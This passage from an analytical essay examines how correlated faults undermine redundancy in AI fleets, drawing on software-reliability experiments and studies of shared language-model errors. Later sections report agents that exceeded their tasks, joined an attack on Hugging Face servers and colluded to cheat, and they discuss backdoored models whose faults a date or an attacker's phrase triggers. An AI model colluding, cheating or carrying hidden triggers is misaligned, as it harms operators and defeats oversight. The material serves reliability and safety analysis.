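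Neither owner can rule out very rare failures by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish how reliable life-critical software is. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, for example, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would take 34 years.

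The case for redundancy assumes that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli say that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

### When separate faults share a cause

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that backup hardware can greatly improve reliability because physical wear causes independent failures, but that the same doesn't immediately follow for design faults in software. A hardware-bound AI can have both kinds of fault. A defective circuit affects one robot, but a flaw in the training data could affect every robot trained on it.

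The pairwise correlation *r* measures how closely the robots' faults go together. It is 0 if a fault in one robot is no guide to the others, and 1 if two robots are always both faulty or both sound. When each robot has a 1% risk and *r* is 0.1, finding one faulty robot raises the chance that another is faulty from 1% to about 11%. In a fleet of *n* robots that each have a probability *p* of being faulty, the variance of the faulty share is

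*p* × (1 − *p*) × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*]

As the fleet grows, 1/*n* shrinks towards zero and the variance tends to *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), so adding robots to an already large fleet hardly reduces it. With *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, or 315 robots, compared with 10 robots for independent faults and 995 for identical copies. The fleet's effective size is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), so by this measure 10,000 robots are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

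A small shared risk can produce this correlation. Suppose the training data have a 0.1% chance of giving every robot the fault, and otherwise each robot has a 0.9% chance of developing it through its own quirks. Each robot's total risk is still about 1%, and *r* is about 0.1. The owner is a tenth as likely to lose the whole fleet as an owner of copies, but will have about 90 faulty robots even when the training data are good.

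### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers sometimes guard against software faults by having several people write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more, which they compare to about 20 years of use.

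Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in roughly 130 tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the results. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

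Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, separately trained robots that passed the same tests would have fewer faults, but the remaining faults would be more alike.

But a shared fault doesn't always cause shared failures. The mistake about cosines made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same test only eight times.

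The experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

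A recent repeat of the experiment with AI programmers had much the same outcome. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 23 models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in the next million. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle, many of the programs wrongly used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest one that contains them.

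In each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 inputs. A fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests, so it isn't surprising that so many faulty programs passed. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program.

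### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different designs and developers.

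Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would have gotten none.

Shared errors can make voting less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

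Some studies report correlations that we can put into the formula for effective size. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. For two answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.91, but it almost disappeared once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question. Asking one model repeatedly therefore removes the random part of its error but leaves the mistake it makes every time.

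The correlation depends heavily on the models and the task:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models correlated at 0.77 on average. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.
- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, but those of a leading model and an open-weight one at only 0.07.
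- In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models correlated at 0.90 on average, but a Claude model and a Gemini model at only 0.12.

Models from the Claude and Gemini families were also tested in the forecasting study, where their errors correlated at 0.74. Two models whose errors look independent on one task may therefore make correlated errors on another.

Operators may be able to predict which models will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used file compression to measure how many patterns two models' answers shared. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs scored 0.17 and the least similar 0.09. Measuring similarity by the answers' meaning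 instead gave almost no such difference. An operator who wanted variety could use the compression measure to choose models, though Tieman and Markou didn't test whether that makes a group of models safer.

All these studies count wrong answers, and a hard question or an error in the answer key can make models look more alike than they are. The studies don't measure how often separately trained AIs would share a serious fault. Still, Bommasani and colleagues' findings on shared training data suggest that *r* would be above zero for 10,000 hardware-bound robots trained on one set of data.

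### How often everything fails at once

Even if the owner knew *r* exactly, they wouldn't know how likely the whole fleet is to fail. In the example with *r* = 0.1, there was a one-in-1,000 chance that every robot was faulty. Suppose instead that there is a 9% chance that the training data are poor. If they are, each robot has an 11% chance of being faulty. Otherwise, no robot is faulty. Each robot's total risk is still about 1%, and *r* is still about 0.1. But now poor data would make about 1,100 of the 10,000 robots faulty, and there is practically no chance that all of them would be.

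Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Chen also gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. The gap grew as Chen added models, so pairwise correlations may be especially misleading for a large fleet.

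The question format also mattered. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model got the same ten wrong. The options had presumably let some models guess correctly. The counts of 17 and ten are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but multiple-choice tests could clearly make failures shared by every model look rarer than they would be in open-ended work.

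### Identical copies in different situations

The two-fleet model also treats copies as alike, though copies with the same weights may behave differently. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were copies of one model. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and of the roughly 1,200 that used the message board, only about 700 joined the attack. Whether an agent found the board depended partly on its task, since the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks.

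A tester who had given one copy a solvable task and no message board would probably have seen nothing wrong. Testing one copy provides evidence about the others only in similar situations. If one situation in 1,000 triggers a fault, a tester who tries 300 random situations has a 74% chance of missing it.

A shared situation can also make agents act alike. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack. Then one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, another reproduced the method and posted it, and participation rose to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. Most of the remaining 5% of agents were copies of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so having different weights didn't keep them out of the attack.

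### A fault that waits for a common trigger

Early warning depends on failures being scattered over time. Hubinger and colleagues' models inserted security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and a robot could have a similar fault. Suppose the hospital group's 10,000 copies work normally for a year and then all fail on the morning of 1 January. By then they will have run for 87.6 million hours without a failure. If those hours were a fair sample of the future, the owner could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 29 million hours. They are not a fair sample, because the fault is triggered by a date that had not yet arrived.

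A staged rollout wouldn't reveal the fault unless the trial included 1 January. An attacker could also create a common trigger. A phrase that makes a robot misbehave might come up by accident only once in 10,000 hours, but an attacker who found it could test it on one copy and then send it to all the others at once.

Separate hardware could help most against common triggers. If the robots' faults were independent, only about 100 would fail on 1 January, and the nurses could cope. But a robot is more likely to learn a date from its training data than from a quirk in its circuits, so robots with the same training data might well share the trigger.

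The owner of the copies could run a few of them with their clocks set a month ahead, so that they reached 1 January before the rest. This wouldn't work for a trigger that nobody could anticipate, such as a particular news event.

The owner could also divide the fleet among ten models, with 1,000 copies of each. If their faults were independent, the chance that at least one model was faulty would be about 10%, but there would be practically no chance that all ten were. The standard deviation of the faulty share would be about 3 percentage points, the same as for 10,000 separate robots with *r* = 0.1. The engineers would have only ten models to test and correct. But ten models trained on similar text would probably share some faults, so they would give less protection than ten independent models, and each extra model would add less than the one before.
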